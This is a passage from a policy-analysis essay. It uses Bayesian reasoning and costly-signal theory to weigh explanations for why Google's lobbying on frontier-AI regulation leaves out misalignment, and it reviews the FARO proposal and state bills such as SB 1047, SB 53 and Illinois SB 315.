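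The G7 could do more than this. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. The task force has no police, but it can blacklist countries that ignore its standards, which cuts them off from financial markets. Brookings, which receives donations from Google, wants AI standards enforced in a comparable way and warns that voluntary ones would be only suggestions. In the summit remarks Brookings quotes, Hassabis asked for a "U.S.-led standards body" working closely with other democracies, but not for a penalty. He proposed a compulsory test in his essay a month later, but only for the American market.

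Technical standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write detailed specifications, which are voluntary until an authority requires them. Google wants the FARO to be able to base safety rules on ISO standards. So Google is willing to let an international text become binding, which is a significant concession, but only if an American regulator adopts it first.

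The talks between the United States and China matter most for a global rule. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) makes that point in its title. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After the presidents met in November, Voice of America reported an agreement on human control of military decisions, but it did not appear in any written statement. None of these agreements places a duty on AI companies, and Google does not seem to have said publicly whether it wants the talks to produce one.

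Google's record in the European Union is harder to explain if the company wants binding rules from a body larger than a single state. EU law binds companies directly in 27 countries, yet Google resisted duties on general-purpose AI in 2022 and 2023 before signing the voluntary code of practice in 2025. A defender could answer that the EU is one more regional regulator from a global point of view, and that few frontier developers are based there.

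Google accepted voluntary terms where forums offered them, and there is no sign that it pressed for binding ones. That fits postponement better than principled sequencing. But in most of these forums governments never proposed binding terms on frontier AI, so Google had few chances to refuse them.

A more basic weakness of the explanation is that the calls for international rules come from Hassabis and his researchers. In its two main American policy papers, Google does not say that a national rule should wait for an international agreement, so if its policy office was deferring to international bodies, it did not give the US government that reason.

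### Starting in the United States

For some time Hassabis did talk as if national rules were nearly useless. He told Axios (2025) at the Paris AI summit that February that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them. "But it has to be international," he said, since nations would otherwise compete. He thought agreement was getting harder, compared the problem to the lack of cooperation on climate, and had no specific recipe for solving it. AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve’, says Google's AI chief* (2025) reported that in June he again said meaningful rules needed international cooperation, which he found "difficult" to achieve given current geopolitics.

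A cynic could call this postponement, since Hassabis named a condition and admitted in the same interview that nobody was likely to meet it. The summits were also turning away from safety. His support for a pause in AI development is conditional too. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate one if every other big AI company was willing to join, and he replied "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). That answer commits him to very little while the other companies show no sign of joining.

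But in July 2026, seventeen months after the Paris interview, Hassabis proposed a Standards Body that could soon control access to the American market. International agreement had come no closer in the meantime. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, and the G7 had just ended without commitments. Someone who only wanted delay would have kept waiting. The proposal is strong evidence against strict deferral, the view that no country should make binding rules until there is an international agreement. If Hassabis still held that view, he would have had no reason to propose a compulsory American test.

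Google's FARO proposal also counts against strict deferral, and it closely fits the export reading. Google hopes that other governments will sign reciprocity agreements with the United States and automatically treat a model as verified once the FARO has verified it. The FARO could then set "the global benchmark" for frontier models. Google made a similar request in March 2025, when it wanted other countries to accept the results of American testing. It therefore wanted to export a home standard before it supported a regulator. Such a standard would help Google commercially, because a company could pass one test and sell in every country that accepts the result.

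Hassabis's version is less clearly an export. He wrote that the American effort would be a "strong starting point for creating shared international standards", which leaves room for other countries to change them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) finds that Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Altman models his plan on the IAEA, which Hassabis had suggested as a model in 2023. His proposed body would certify countries as well as companies, and would use access to models and markets to make them comply.

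Automatic recognition could widen the gap. The EU's code of practice covers loss of control, but Google's outline of the FARO does not. If the EU agreed to accept the FARO's verification in place of its own, a developer might no longer have to assess that risk for anyone. This would depend on the agreement's terms. European negotiators could insist on keeping the requirement, though Google's proposal contains nothing that would help them do so.

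Cross-border harm also cannot explain why Google left misalignment out of the FARO's membership test, because Google included cyberattacks and engineered viruses, which cross borders at least as easily. Hassabis told Perrigo that one of his two main worries was whether people could stay in charge of self-improving systems, so he did not think international standards were only about misuse.

A defender of Google could reasonably answer the charge of inconsistency by arguing that starting in America is the quickest route to an international rule. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, and a test for its market would also bind foreign companies that want American customers. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, said in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe will have to follow the American lead. The Financial Action Task Force began with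 a few rich countries, and Ho and colleagues note that many countries outside it now apply its standards because they see a benefit. Hassabis also continued to address international governance after his proposal. On December 1, 2026, he publicly backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the importance of governing AI. IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026), a Chinese news report, presented this as a call for the world to manage AI risks together.

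China is the main difficulty for this route. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* says it is unclear why China would heed an American standards body. A Chinese developer with enough customers at home could ignore the American test, and the Chinese government might be less willing to join a system that its main rival had designed. Ho and colleagues described this problem with governance clubs in 2023. An American rule would still have some use, since it would cover the companies in the club, but it might never become a global rule.

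A defender who replies this way also has to give up the claim that national rules must wait. If an American rule was the way to reach an international one, Google could have asked for it in March 2025, when it asked for voluntary evaluations instead. Perhaps Google expected the Trump administration to refuse, which is plausible, but then politics in Washington caused the delay, not a preference for international bodies.

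## What behaviour would tell the explanations apart

Suppose an American state proposes an expensive law on frontier models and Google opposes it. All three explanations predict this, because the law would cost Google money, might lock in the wrong safety methods and could not control a technology that crosses borders. Google's opposition would therefore be almost no evidence for one explanation over the others.

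An observation helps us choose between two explanations only if it is much more probable under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the first probability by the second. If Google would oppose the state law with probability 0.9 under the commercial explanation and 0.85 under the research-problem explanation, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06. Someone who began by thinking the two equally probable would, after seeing Google oppose the law, favour the commercial explanation by only 1.06 to 1.

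The ratio depends on which explanations are being compared. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, a guide to this kind of reasoning for political scientists, give the example of a murder suspect's glove found at the scene. The glove is strong evidence of guilt if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, Google's opposition to a rule strongly suggests self-interest if the alternative is a company that welcomes regulation, but not if the alternative is a company that sincerely thinks the rule premature.

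Some political scientists classify evidence by the type of test it provides. In the newsletter *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, a "straw in the wind" gives a hypothesis some support but is far from definitive, while a "hoop test" is one a hypothesis must pass to remain a serious candidate. Most of Google's lobbying record is straw-in-the-wind evidence. Fairfield and Charman would drop these labels because evidence differs in degree, which the likelihood ratio already measures.

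### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that a company would be unlikely to take unless it believed what it says, because the act would otherwise harm its interests. Google's statement that AI is "too important not to regulate" is not a costly signal, since a company that hoped to avoid regulation could say the same thing without losing anything.

A company can make even a formal promise without intending to change anything if nobody monitors it and breaking it carries no penalty. The safety promises that Google and 15 other companies made to the Biden administration had neither monitoring nor penalties. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no items, using public evidence that it had kept these promises. The average score was 53 per cent, and only 17 per cent on protecting model weights.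 Google and the five other members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. A low score may mean that a company kept a promise without publishing the evidence.

Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguished four ways in which a signal can be costly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied them to AI. Google could use all four to show that it takes misalignment seriously:

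| Mechanism | When the company pays | Possible act by Google |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Sign a contract to pay a large sum if it releases a model that fails a deception test |
| Sunk cost | At the start, with no way to recover the money | Build a testing centre that any developer may use |
| Instalment cost | Repeatedly, in the future | Give outside evaluators access to the internals of every new model |
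| Reducible cost | At the start, but later benefits can offset it | Design models whose reasoning people can follow, which might eventually attract cautious customers |

An act can distinguish a sincere company from an insincere one only if its cost is neither too low nor too high. Suppose an act improves Google's reputation by an amount worth 2, and a company that sincerely fears misalignment also values the added safety at 3. An insincere company will do it only if it costs less than 2, and a sincere one only if it costs less than 5. If the act costs 1, both will do it, and if it costs 4, only the sincere company will. If it costs 6, neither will, so a refusal would not show that Google was insincere. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) makes the same qualification, that the cost must not be too burdensome for honest companies. It also recommends looking for signals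 that are hard to fake. One example would be a report that outside evaluators publish without Google's approval, because Google could not produce a good result just by wanting one.

Google DeepMind's research on misalignment is weaker evidence than its expense suggests. Customers do not want an agent that hacks a ticketing system to get them cinema seats, so a purely commercial company would also pay for some of this research. The research also shows concern about the danger rather than a view about rules. Google would reveal more by supporting a binding rule on misalignment that was likely to delay its own next model.

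Costly signals can also lose their value over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses two reasons this can happen when a country tries to reassure its rivals. The country may grow so powerful that a loss that once seemed large becomes trivial, and its leaders or their aims may change. Both problems apply to companies. A billion-dollar penalty might deter Google today but not if advanced AI multiplied its profits. Hassabis proposed compulsory testing only a month before he stopped running the laboratory.

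### Predictions under six conditions

The predictions of the three explanations differ most when one condition changes and the others stay the same. The commercial explanation sometimes gives more than one prediction, because avoiding costs, catching up with rivals and protecting a lead are different motives.

| Condition | Commercial | Research-problem | International-deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
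| A cheap rule aimed at misalignment | Accepts it, or does not care | Supports it if it produces evidence; opposes it if it fixes a method | Opposes it if it is national; supports it if it is international |
| A costly rule that binds all rivals equally | Opposes it to avoid the cost, or welcomes it to stop rivals getting ahead | Judges it by the science behind it, whatever the price | Opposes it if it is national; supports it if it is international |
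| A binding international offer | Judges it by its cost and by which rivals it covers | Supports it only if the science is ready | Supports it, even at some cost |
| A new, reliable test for deception | Does not support compulsory testing unless it is profitable | Drops its objection and supports compulsory testing | Wants an international body to require the test |
| A gain or loss of competitive lead | Changes its position | Keeps its position | Keeps its position |
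| Public positions compared with those of trade groups it funds | Groups oppose rules that Google accepts in public | Both make the same argument about immature science | Both oppose national rules and support international ones |

A cheap rule might require every frontier developer to state whether it had tested a model for deception and what it found. Google already publishes a chapter on loss of control for Gemini 4 Argon, so complying would cost it very little. If Google still objected, the cost of compliance could hardly be the reason. It might fear that the rule would grow into an expensive one, which is a different commercial motive. In that case, a clause limiting later additions should reduce its opposition.

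Comparing Google's responses to two costly rules is a better test than looking at its response to one. For example, one rule could require strict protection of model weights, which security engineers understand fairly well, and the other could require developers to prove that their models are aligned, which nobody knows how to do. If Google accepted the security rule and opposed the alignment rule, that would favour the research-problem explanation. If it opposed both equally, cost would be the more likely reason. The comparison works only if the two rules would cost Google about the same and bind the same rivals.

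An international offer is close to a hoop test for the deferral explanation. If governments, including those of the United States and China, offered a treaty with inspections and penalties and Google lobbied against it, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. Google's support would be much weaker evidence for it, because a company that feared falling behind would also welcome a rule that slowed every competitor. The terms would matter too, since Google could sincerely want international rules and still reject a treaty that left out China or that nobody could enforce.

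A reliable test for deception would do the same for the research-problem explanation, but people would have to agree beforehand on what counted as reliable. Researchers could train some models to deceive, mix them with ordinary models and ask testers to pick them out. Google could say in advance what success rate would justify a compulsory test. Otherwise it could keep rejecting new tests as inadequate, and its critics could dismiss any objection as an excuse. Hassabis accepted the principle when he wrote that a requirement could follow once testing was "effective and robust", but he did not specify a success rate.

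Only the commercial explanation predicts that Google's views will change with its place in the race. To test this, analysts have to say beforehand which way they expect the views to change. One change of position would not prove much, because new models, accidents and elections often come at about the same time. It would be far more convincing if Google supported a strict rule when it was behind, withdrew its support after taking the lead and supported the rule again after falling behind.

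Public statements can also serve as weak advance commitments. In the Frazier and Walker interview, Frazier asked whether international rules should come first, and Walker answered that "you can pursue parallel tracks". Google would not be fined for abandoning that view, but legislators could quote Walker's answer if the company later opposed a federal bill on the grounds that there was no international agreement yet.

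### Support for a rule when a stricter one is likely

Companies sometimes support a rule because they expect something worse. *The “Problem of Preferences”* (Broockman, 2012) examines American business groups before Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, in 1965. A representative of the National Association of Manufacturers said that industry could strongly support the provision now known as Medicare Part B. Newly opened archives showed that the association did not want Medicare to pass. Business groups and their allies promoted more limited alternatives because they thought a larger programme was otherwise inevitable. A historian who relied on their public statements would have concluded that they wanted Medicare.

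Google may have faced a similar choice in June 2026, when it proposed the FARO. Axios reports that the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight that month with an export-control order, and that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of its new model to government-vetted partners. Hassabis called the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call". Any company that feared the same treatment could prefer a predictable regulator to sudden orders, even if its first choice was no regulator.

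Anthropic and OpenAI published their own federal frameworks in June, according to Lawfare, and in July the White House was reviewing a proposal for a regulator modelled on FINRA. The FARO proposal therefore shows that Google preferred this kind of regulator to some likely alternatives, but it doesn't show that Google preferred such a regulator to none at all.

Broockman recommends comparing what a group says at different times, to different audiences and under different political conditions. If Google kept lobbying for the FARO after the threat of sudden orders faded, that would suggest real support, but if it lost interest, the proposal was probably an attempt to avoid something worse. This test would help separate the commercial explanation from the research-problem explanation, because the state of the science does not depend on what the White House threatens to do.

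### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented. They show how evidence should change someone's mind, not how probable the explanations really are.

Google could have several motives at once, but the calculation only works with explanations that exclude one another, so each of the three is treated as a possible main cause of the gap. Fairfield and Charman handle mixed motives by defining finer categories, such as "mostly" one motive or both "in relatively equal measure". Asking only about the main cause is simpler, but it hides cases in which two motives matter about equally.

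Each explanation starts with a probability of one third. Suppose Google supports a national regulator for frontier models but asks for no test of misalignment. Assume that this would happen with probability 0.6 under the commercial explanation, 0.5 under the research-problem explanation and 0.2 under the deferral explanation, which fits badly with a national regulator. Because the starting probabilities are equal, each new probability is that explanation's number divided by the total of 1.3:

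- Commercial: 0.6 ÷ 1.3 = 0.46
- Research-problem: 0.5 ÷ 1.3 = 0.38
- International-deferral: 0.2 ÷ 1.3 = 0.15

The deferral explanation has lost more than half its probability, but the other two are still close, since their likelihood ratio is only 1.2.

Now suppose that researchers develop good tests for deception and Google opposes making them compulsory. Assume the probability of this is 0.6 under the commercial explanation, 0.1 under the research-problem explanation and 0.5 under the deferral explanation. The research-problem probability is low because, under that explanation, Google was waiting for such tests. Multiplying each explanation's probabilities for the two observations gives 0.36, 0.05 and 0.10, which add up to 0.51. Dividing by that total gives 0.71 for the commercial explanation, 0.10 for the research-problem explanation and 0.20 for the deferral explanation. Most of the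 shift between the first two explanations comes from the second observation, which has a likelihood ratio of 6 between them.

If Google had instead supported compulsory tests, the probabilities for the second step would have been 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, and the research-problem explanation would have ended with the highest probability, 0.57.

The answer also depends on the assumptions. A defender of Google might argue that a sincere company could oppose compulsory tests even after good ones existed, perhaps because developers would learn to train their models to pass. Someone else might argue that a Google driven by commercial interest would often support the tests, because they would also bind its rivals. The table shows how these arguments change the answer when Google opposes the tests.

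| Assumptions | Commercial | Research-problem | International-deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A sincere Google opposes the tests with probability 0.4, not 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A commercial Google opposes the tests with probability 0.3, not 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Both changes | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Original numbers, but starting from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

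With both changes, the research-problem explanation becomes slightly more probable than the commercial one, even though Google's behaviour is the same. The starting probabilities matter less here, since even someone who began 60 per cent confident in the research-problem explanation would end up favouring the commercial one under the original numbers. *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research* (Fairfield and Charman, 2018) cites statisticians' advice to show results from different starting points for this reason.

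The second set of probabilities must also take the first observation into account. If Google wanted to leave rules to international bodies but had already supported a national regulator, the probability that it would oppose national tests might be lower than 0.5. Lowering it to 0.3 would reduce the deferral explanation's final probability from 0.20 to 0.13. Likewise, ten lobbying letters that repeat one argument should count for little more than one letter, because the other nine are easy to predict after the first.

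In their 2017 guide, Fairfield and Charman warn that any such numbers are partly arbitrary. They value the method for training intuition and locating disagreements. In this example, two people who disagree about Google's motive can find that their disagreement is about whether a sincere company would oppose a good test, which is a narrower question they could look for evidence on.

### A company with two offices

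The divided-company hypothesis is that Google may not have a single motive. Its researchers and lobbyists could do their jobs honestly and still produce the gap, because nobody was responsible for making their work agree.

Google's formal structure makes it plausible that its lobbyists and its laboratory work separately. According to Google's *Transparency*, a web page about its political activity, Karan Bhatia oversees the lobbying team in the United States and works with Walker, who reports to the chief executive, Pichai. A committee of independent directors reviews the lobbying every year. The page describes no role for safety researchers. In this structure, Pichai is the lowest-ranking person with authority over both the lobbyists and the laboratory. But the separation is not complete, because the white paper draws on the laboratory's work.

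Adding the divided-company hypothesis to the calculation would change the result even without new evidence. Fairfield and Charman say that an analyst who thinks of a new explanation must start again, so each of the four would begin with a probability of one quarter. If a divided company would produce the two observations with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, the commercial explanation would end at 0.44 instead of 0.71, and the divided-company hypothesis at 0.37. Leaving out a plausible explanation can therefore make the others look much better supported than they are.

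Several kinds of evidence would reveal a divided company:

- Internal drafts could show whether anyone asked the safety researchers to comment on policy papers. If nobody did, the omission of misalignment looks like neglect. If the researchers proposed a passage on misalignment and a lobbyist removed it because of its cost, the commercial explanation is better.
- The two offices would differ on subjects where Google had no money at stake, and each would say much the same thing to every audience. Google's report to the OECD, which discusses deceptive alignment, would be good evidence if it were known which office wrote that passage.
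- The gap would shrink if Google gave researchers a say in its policy papers, even if nothing changed in the cost of rules, the science or international politics.
- Companies without this division would have a smaller gap. Amodei both runs Anthropic and writes policy proposals, and Axios reports that he wants a federal agency able to block a model's release from the first day. Anthropic differs from Google in many other ways, so the comparison would need more than two companies.

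The white paper and Hassabis's essay fit the hypothesis fairly well. They appeared 19 days apart, but only the essay proposed tests for deception. Alternatively, Google may benefit from having one voice to reassure people who worry about catastrophe and another to ask for lighter rules. Its lobbyists' response to a bill containing Hassabis's tests would help decide between the two explanations. If the lobbyists worked against the bill while Google kept promoting his essay, the division would look deliberate.

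Neglect also becomes a less convincing explanation with time. Frazier raised loss of control with Walker directly in July 2026. If Google's later policy papers still left it out, Walker would at least have known about the omission and accepted it. He could have done so because of cost, doubts about the science or a preference for international rules. The divided-company hypothesis may therefore explain how the gap began but not why it lasts.

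### Lobbying without a public position

All these tests require knowing what Google wants, which it often does not say. The Markup's 2025 investigation *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially*, published with CalMatters, found that Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year but had publicly stated its position on only one, about online age verification.

One of the other bills, AB 566, required web browsers to let users automatically tell websites not to share their personal data. Google emailed small-business owners asking them to sign a petition against it. The petition carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council, a group that Google helps to fund, and did not mention Google. The bill's author, Josh Lowenthal, learned of the emails from a reporter. Google also reported paying the California Chamber of Commerce almost $100,000 for lobbying that year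 and TechNet $2,500. Both groups opposed the bill, though the payments may have covered other bills too. The episode shows how Google can oppose a bill without saying so, but it doesn't show what Google thinks of AI safety rules, because AB 566 concerned privacy rather than misalignment.

It also shows why silence is poor evidence. Suppose Google would oppose a certain bill with probability 0.8 under one explanation and 0.2 under another. If it always announced its opposition, silence would be four times as probable under the second explanation. If it announced its opposition only once in 17 times, the chance of silence would be about 0.95 under the first explanation and 0.99 under the second. The likelihood ratio would be nearly 1, and an observer would learn almost nothing. (The California figure covers one state and one year, so it is only a rough guide to Google's habits.)

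Trade groups can supply some of the missing evidence, but it needs careful handling. Google's 2025 list, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, includes TechNet, NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the US Chamber of Commerce. It also includes the American Civil Liberties Union and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which often want opposite things from government. Google says that funding a group does not mean endorsing its entire agenda, and that must be true with a list this varied. For any given AI bill, an analyst could probably find a group on the list that opposes it.

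Companies and their associations may also divide the work of citing sources. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments to US agencies on AI. For comments of equal length, trade groups and coalitions cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses did, and more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on informal sources while their associations supply the legal and government ones. A fair comparison would therefore include the comments of Google's associations as well as its own.

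The study suggests another test of the research-problem explanation. Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals, although companies often call for evidence-based policy. If Google's lobbyists believed that the science of misalignment was too immature for rules, they could easily cite Google DeepMind's own papers on what researchers can't yet measure. If their comments on frontier safety repeatedly mentioned immature science but cited none of these papers, that would be some evidence that they don't hold this belief.

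Investors have already complained about a similar mismatch on climate policy. A shareholder proposal in *Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, published by the investor network PRI, objected that Alphabet was funding groups that cast doubt on climate science or opposed policies in line with the Paris Agreement. It asked Alphabet to adopt clear public criteria for dealing with such conflicts, not to leave the groups. Similar criteria for AI would make the trade-group test much stronger. If an association opposed a rule on misalignment that Google publicly supported, Google could object publicly or stop paying for that lobbying. If Google knew about the conflict and did neither, that would be better evidence of what it wanted than its membership alone.

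## What Google did when circumstances changed

Between 2024 and 2026, American legislators proposed AI laws that varied widely in strength, Google took the lead in the AI race and then lost it, and the Trump administration restricted other companies' models. The three explanations predict different responses to some of these changes. Likelihood ratios for real events are rough judgements, and most of those here are close to 1, because Google often didn't state its position publicly or acted in a way consistent with all three explanations.

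### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, one of the first American bills written for frontier models. It applied only to very large models, roughly those that cost more than $100 million to train. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), developers would have had to test whether these models could enable mass-casualty events, major cyberattacks or CBRN weapons. Developers who lied to the state about their tests would have been guilty of perjury. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, adds that developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to be able to shut the model down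 in an emergency, which would have helped against misaligned models as well as misused ones.

Korte and Gardiner (2024) reported in *Big Tech and the little guy* that Google at first left most of the criticism to trade groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. In June, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, Alice Friend, wrote to assembly members and the governor's administration, arguing that the bill would inadvertently undercut innovation without substantially addressing known risks. Google also told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment".

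These arguments are consistent with all three explanations. A bill that undercuts innovation costs Google money, a bill that misses the known risks may be premature, and a bill that drives developers elsewhere shows why one state can't regulate AI alone.

Some details slightly favour the commercial explanation. The bill covered any company doing business in California, so it would have applied to OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic too. Google still opposed it, as it had opposed the top tier of the EU's AI Act. This suggests that Google was motivated more by avoiding costs than by fear of falling behind. CSIS notes that the bill also placed duties on companies that provide computing power, and Google runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses.

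Anthropic, by comparison, offered to support the bill if legislators removed most of the enforcement that could take place before any harm occurred. Developers would instead write their own safety plans, and would share liability if a poor plan contributed materially to a catastrophe. A company that took the danger seriously but distrusted the available tests could reasonably have asked for these changes. Lovely calls Google's opposition "unusually strong" and Anthropic's letter the nearest thing to support from the industry.

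If Google would oppose such a bill with probability 0.9 under the commercial explanation and 0.7 under the research-problem explanation, its opposition would favor the commercial explanation by a ratio of about 1.3. Opposition is about as likely under the deferral explanation as under the commercial one, so it doesn't help distinguish those two.

SB 1047 also protected employees who reported dangerous models to the state, even if no law had been broken, which put only a light burden on companies. Such reports could reveal misalignment that a company had kept to itself, so someone who thinks the science needs more evidence has a reason to support these protections. Google declined to tell The Markup its view of them. Its refusal is no more than a hint, since companies have many reasons to keep quiet about whistleblowers.

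### The DeepMind employees who disagreed

On September 9, 2024, while the bill was on Governor Gavin Newsom's desk, current and former employees of AI companies published a statement supporting it. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counts 113 signatories and cites the San Francisco Standard's finding that 37 of them worked for companies opposing the bill. Of these, 19 were at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

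The signatories thought it "feasible and appropriate for frontier AI companies to test" whether their models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). This means not everyone close to the research thought testing was premature. But the examples in their statement were biological weapons and cyberattacks, for which tests are more mature, so someone could sign it and still believe that nobody knows how to test for deception.

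The statement also bears on the hypothesis that Google is divided. An employee who publicly contradicts an employer takes a risk, so these 19 people were probably sincere. But Google DeepMind has thousands of employees, and almost any laboratory of that size would have 19 dissenters. It would be more informative to know whether Friend's office asked any of them about the bill before she wrote her letter.

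Newsom vetoed SB 1047 later that month and commissioned a report on what to do instead.

### The state laws Google says it supported

In its June 2026 white paper, Google wrote that it had "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks" and measures such as incident reporting. It did not name any of the laws or say when it had supported them. By contrast, Google's public policy website gives the title, number and sponsors of federal jobs bills it supports, including the AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S.3339) from Senators Banks and Hassan.

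These are the main state bills on frontier models:

| Bill | Main duties | Google's known position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Test models, give reasonable assurance against catastrophe, be able to shut models down | Opposed | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Unclear | Signed, September 2025 |
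| RAISE Act, New York | Similar to SB 53 after late changes | Unclear, though Alphabet lobbied on it | Signed, December 2025 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Publish a safety framework and have independent auditors check it every year | Unclear, though three of its trade groups opposed it | Passed, 2026 |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months | On the other side from Anthropic | Proposed, 2026 |

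Google's description fits SB 53 and the final RAISE Act best. It could also include Illinois's SB 315, but that bill requires audits, which the other two do not, and Google does not mention them.

The date of Google's support matters because in March 2025 the company asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. If Google backed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, it accepted a state law within about six months of that request, which would be a real change of position. If it backed the bill only after the signing, it conceded nothing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis for a hearing on September 11, lists Anthropic in support and TechNet as opposed unless the bill was amended. Google belongs to TechNet but may not have shared its position, since Anthropic was a member during the fight over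 SB 1047 and took a milder position than the group.

New York's RAISE Act changed so much between its introduction and the governor's signature that any claim that Google supported it needs to specify the version. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. That December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the governor had crossed out the text and replaced it with wording almost identical to SB 53. An early version had required outside audits, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* attributes the removal of that requirement to months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence". A week before the Axios report, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) had named Alphabet and Meta as companies concentrating their New York spending on bills like this one. Alphabet therefore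 cared about the outcome, but the spending doesn't show which changes it asked for.

Even early support for SB 53 would have been weak evidence of Google's sincerity, because an insincere company would also readily support a law whose main duty it had already taken on. Google had taken on that duty sixteen months before SB 53 became law, when it published a safety framework. CSIS compared the state bills and found that the strictest had failed, while those that matched existing industry practice had passed.

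However, most of the American bills in the CSIS comparison cover loss of control. If Google supported one of these, it accepted a state legal duty concerning misalignment and then left the subject out of its national plan. It had accepted a similar duty in Europe when it signed the code of practice. Neither cost nor immature science explains this well, since the duty cost little to meet and required no test of alignment.

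McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google was helping states write safety rules for chatbots while pushing for loopholes, and that technology companies wanted wording that would exempt some of their key products. This is another reason to be careful with the word "supported". The laws deal with harm to users, including children, rather than misalignment, so the lobbying is only indirect evidence. But it fits the commercial explanation better than the others, because deciding which chatbots a child-safety law should cover doesn't require knowing how to detect a deceptive model.

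### Audits in Illinois and Massachusetts

Illinois's SB 315 is the best test so far of whether Google's trade groups oppose what Google accepts in public. The bill made Illinois the first American state to require yearly independent safety audits of AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately answer reporters' questions about it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*.

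Three groups that Google belongs to, the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, did oppose SB 315, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. They argued that the audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, no auditing methods and no agreed safety standards.

The groups' claim that nobody was ready to do the audits is the argument from immature science, and a sincere believer could make it. But in its June white paper, Google wrote that "well-established professional audit organizations" could carry out yearly procedural audits in the near term. These audits check whether a company followed its own framework, which is also the purpose of the Illinois audits.

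Such a mismatch is more likely under the commercial explanation than under the research-problem explanation. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, the likelihood ratio is 2, the largest for any of the state bills.

Google has a reasonable defence, because a company could sincerely prefer a single national audit to fifty different state ones. Its audits would be national, confidential and, in Walker's description, voluntary, while the Illinois audits would be compulsory in one state. The groups also speak for many other members. But if Google's objection to SB 315 was that states should not require these audits, it could have said so. It could also have endorsed the bill, as OpenAI did despite facing the same competition.

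The Massachusetts proposal goes further because its evaluators would assess the risks themselves, three times a year, instead of checking a company's paperwork. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* puts Google and OpenAI on the opposite side from Anthropic. OpenAI had accepted yearly audits in Illinois, so its limit seems to lie between the two bills. Evaluations every four months are expensive, and assessing catastrophic risk depends much more on immature science than checking procedures does. If Google did oppose the proposal, these two motives are equally plausible, so the ratio is close to 1.

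### Behind, ahead and behind again

Google's place in the AI race has changed at least twice. These changes should affect its lobbying requests only under the commercial explanation. In 2023 Google was struggling to catch up with ChatGPT. By late 2025 it had improved Gemini so much that OpenAI declared a "code red", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). By the summer of 2026 Google had fallen back. It had announced its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in May but had not released it by late July. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a Bloomberg report that Google delayed the model because it was not good enough at some coding tasks.

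A company that mainly feared falling behind would have supported common rules in 2023, lost interest in late 2025 and returned to them in 2026. Google's behavior fits only the last part. In 2023, when it was behind, it asked European negotiators to reject a rule that would have bound all the leading developers. In late 2025, when it was ahead, there is no sign that it changed its requests. It proposed the FARO in June 2026, when it was behind again.

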